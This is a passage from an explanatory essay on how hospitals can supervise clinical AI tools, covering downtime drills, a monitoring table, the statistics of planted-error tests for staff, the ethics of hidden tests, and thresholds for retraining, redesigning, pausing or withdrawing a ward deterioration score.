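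Reading first avoids this problem for scans and scores. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the hospital gets a record of unaided performance on every case. One physicist in the study by Ehsan and colleagues held a weekly bet, with a free coffee at stake, on who could best predict the AI's plan before anyone ran it. The bet gave people quick feedback on their own judgment.

Simulation is better for failures that are rare or dangerous. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research showing that heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying. That research supports practice in general, but doesn't show how often an anaesthetist should rehearse a closed-loop failure. Twice a year might be enough for an anaesthetist who also gives anaesthetics by hand every week, but too little for one who never does.

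A downtime drill tests the whole ward instead of one person. Ward 6 could return to paper charts for an hour while a senior nurse from another ward watches the live score and steps in if it flags someone the staff have missed. The drill might reveal that the charts are out of date, or that only two people remember how often to take observations. Drills should happen at night as well as during the day.

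### A monitoring plan

van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators. A hospital also needs to know how much effort the supervision takes and how it affects staff.

| What to measure | How | Worrying pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided performance | Comparable cases without the output, twice a year | A steady fall, or a growing gap between results with and without the system |
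| Wrong outputs accepted | Planted test errors and a review of real ones | A rise, especially after an update or a quiet spell |
| Right outputs rejected | The same test cases | A rise after a run of false alarms or a widely discussed error |
| Override rate | The system's log | A fall to nearly zero when the product hasn't improved |
| Time spent checking | The log, plus occasional observation | Less time than it takes to read the output, or more than the rota allows |
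| Confidence | The baseline questions, repeated | Confidence rises while test results fall |
| Burnout | The same questionnaire as at baseline | A rise among the people who do most of the checking |
| Sickness and turnover | Personnel records | A rise that similar wards without the system don't share |

The number of overrides is an upper limit on the number of errors staff caught. Suppose a product produces 1,000 outputs a month, of which 50 are wrong. Staff override 60 outputs in the first month, but only five in a month a year later. If the product still makes 50 errors a month, staff now accept at least 45 of them. But the product may have improved and now make only about five errors a month. To find out, somebody has to check a random sample of outputs without relying on the overrides. The log should also record whether anyone opened each output, because staff can't override what they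 no longer look at, as with the chart summaries that clinicians gradually stopped using.

A stable override rate is weak evidence that supervision still works, since staff may be overriding correct outputs. The hospital still needs test cases to count how often staff accept wrong outputs and how often they override correct ones.

Unaided results are only comparable if the cases are similar. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that clinicians tend to get more support on hard cases, so those who use AI most may look worse later because their cases were harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as big as the one in Poland, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before and 820 after. A department may be able to do that many, but one doctor could take years. The Japanese researchers used a running total of how far each result was above or below expectation,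 which can reveal a gradual decline sooner than comparing one quarter with the next.

Confidence scores are useful mainly alongside test results, so a rise in confidence isn't a good reason for a manager to cancel the next test. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that 27% of participants using AI to judge news stories reported getting better at detecting false ones while their measured performance got worse. In the cancer service, confidence rose in the early months, before staff began to say that their intuition was rusting.

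Sickness and turnover are hard to interpret on one ward. If three of 24 staff leave in one year and six the next, the increase could easily be due to chance or to something other than AI. Comparing several wards helps, and so does asking people why they are leaving. Having to check the output of a poor AI product is unlikely to be a nurse's only reason, but she may be more willing to mention it once she has decided to leave.

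The hospital should repeat the relevant tests after every update instead of waiting for the next scheduled round. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) recommends routine local audits of AI systems, especially after updates. It also warns that scans on which AI flags nothing may be the riskiest, because the absence of a flag can make a radiologist search less thoroughly. The test cases should therefore include sick patients with reassuring scores as well as false alarms.

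### What planted errors can and can't measure

Real errors may be too rare to measure how well staff catch them. If a product is wrong once in 100 outputs, a reviewer would have to check about 2,000 outputs to encounter 20 errors. Giving staff test cases with deliberate errors is quicker.

Suppose a nurse catches 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%, so she might miss nearly half of such errors or very few. The test therefore can't show whether she is better or worse than a colleague who caught 14 or 18. The hospital would need about 250 planted errors to measure her rate to within five percentage points, which is too many to be practical.

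If ten nurses together catch 160 of 200 errors, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. That is good enough to judge how the team is doing, but it treats the 200 answers as unrelated, and a nurse who misses one error is more likely to miss others. If a tenth of the variation in the answers comes from differences between nurses, the 200 answers are only as informative as about 69 unrelated ones. The interval for the wider staff would then run from roughly 71% to 89%. Testing 20 nurses on ten errors each would be more informative than testing ten nurses on 20.

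The team's average can also hide very low individual scores. Eight nurses who each catch 19 of 20 errors and two who each catch four would also total 160 out of 200. A score of four out of 20 is informative even for one nurse, because the top of its confidence interval is only about 44%. The hospital shouldn't rank people by these scores, but it can use very low ones to find nurses who need help soon.

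The proportion of test cases that contain errors affects both the length of the test and its realism. If one case in 20 contains an error, 200 planted errors require 4,000 cases. At 30 seconds per case, ten nurses would need three hours and 20 minutes each. With an error in every fifth case, they would need only 50 minutes each, but they would soon learn to expect errors and would probably look harder than they do on the ward. The shorter test is more practical, as long as the manager remembers that it probably overstates how well the nurses catch errors on the ward.

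### Whether to plant errors in real work

The argument for testing people without warning is that they check more carefully when they know they're being tested. A hidden test during an ordinary shift, when a nurse is tired and has six other patients, would come closer to measuring how carefully she usually checks.

Testing staff by secretly planting errors during real care could hurt someone. If a planted low score leads a nurse to overlook a sick patient, the hospital has caused the harm it was trying to prevent. A planted false alarm is less dangerous, but it still takes her away from patients who need her. At five minutes each, 200 false alarms would take almost 17 hours of nursing time. No hospital should plant errors in a live deterioration score or in the settings of a pump or ventilator attached to a patient.

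Hidden tests are more practical in image reading. A department could add old scans with known answers to a radiologist's list and have the software reveal the test as soon as she finishes, before any report leaves the department. An urgent scan might still have to wait behind a test scan, so tests should stop when the list is long.

Hidden tests also deceive staff, and many nurses already feel that AI systems are watching them. The hospital can reduce the deception by telling everyone beforehand how many tests to expect and who will see the results, but not which cases are tests. Staff representatives should have a say in the rules. If the hospital has promised to keep practice scores out of appraisals, the same promise should cover these tests, because staff will probably stop giving honest answers to a manager who breaks it even once.

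Feedback affects morale as much as secrecy does. A clinician who misses a planted error should hear about it privately and quickly, and see what she could have noticed. She should also hear about the errors she caught. If most of the team missed the same error, the manager should tell everyone that most of them missed it.

For most wards, announced practice cases are a better choice than hidden tests because nobody has to be deceived. Scores on practice cases overestimate how well staff do on a normal shift, but a drop from one round to the next is still a warning. The hospital can keep hidden tests for work where an error could be fatal and where it can insert a fake case safely.

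### Rules for retraining, redesigning, pausing and withdrawing

The hospital should decide before the launch what results would make it act. Once it has paid for a system and changed the rota around it, people will find reasons to wait for another month of data. Here are some possible rules for Ward 6, with invented thresholds. Each hospital would have to choose its own thresholds according to the harm an error could do.

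| Response | When to use it | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Staff catch fewer than 75% of planted errors in two rounds, or a fifth of the people on the rota have never trained | The ward passes a new set of cases |
| Redesign | More than half of staff miss the same error, or checking takes more time than the rota allows for two months | The supplier or hospital changes the screen, settings or staffing, then tests the change |
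| Pause | The system contributes to serious harm, its data feed fails, or an update changes its results without warning | Somebody finds the cause and shows that the repair works |
| Withdraw | Two attempts at repair have failed, or staff do no better with the system than without it | The ward returns permanently to its previous method or a tested replacement |

The retraining rule requires two bad rounds because chance alone will sometimes produce one. If staff catch 80% of errors, about one in 29 rounds of 200 errors will still come out below 75%. With two rounds a year, that gives roughly a 30% chance of at least one false warning in five years. A quick repeat test costs less than retraining a ward that doesn't need it. Under the rule for serious harm, one case is enough for a pause.

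When many people make the same mistake, redesign should come before more training. If the score appears without a warning that the breathing rate is missing, the manager could spend years training every new nurse to check for it. An on-screen message would help all of them, including an agency nurse who arrived that evening.

The rules should also name the people responsible for applying them. Any nurse should be able to report a trigger, and one person on each shift should have the authority to pause the score without first reaching the supplier or the finance director. Otherwise the night staff may keep using a score they know is faulty because nobody on duty can pause it. A different person, who didn't choose the product, should decide when to restart it.

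A pause is only safe if the ward can manage without the system. If staff have forgotten how to judge patients without the score, switching it off could be more dangerous than leaving it on, and the rule will be useless when the ward needs it. The manager should treat a failed downtime drill as urgently as a faulty product. Until the ward passes a repeat drill, she could arrange for an experienced nurse from another ward to be on call, so that somebody can still pause the score at night.
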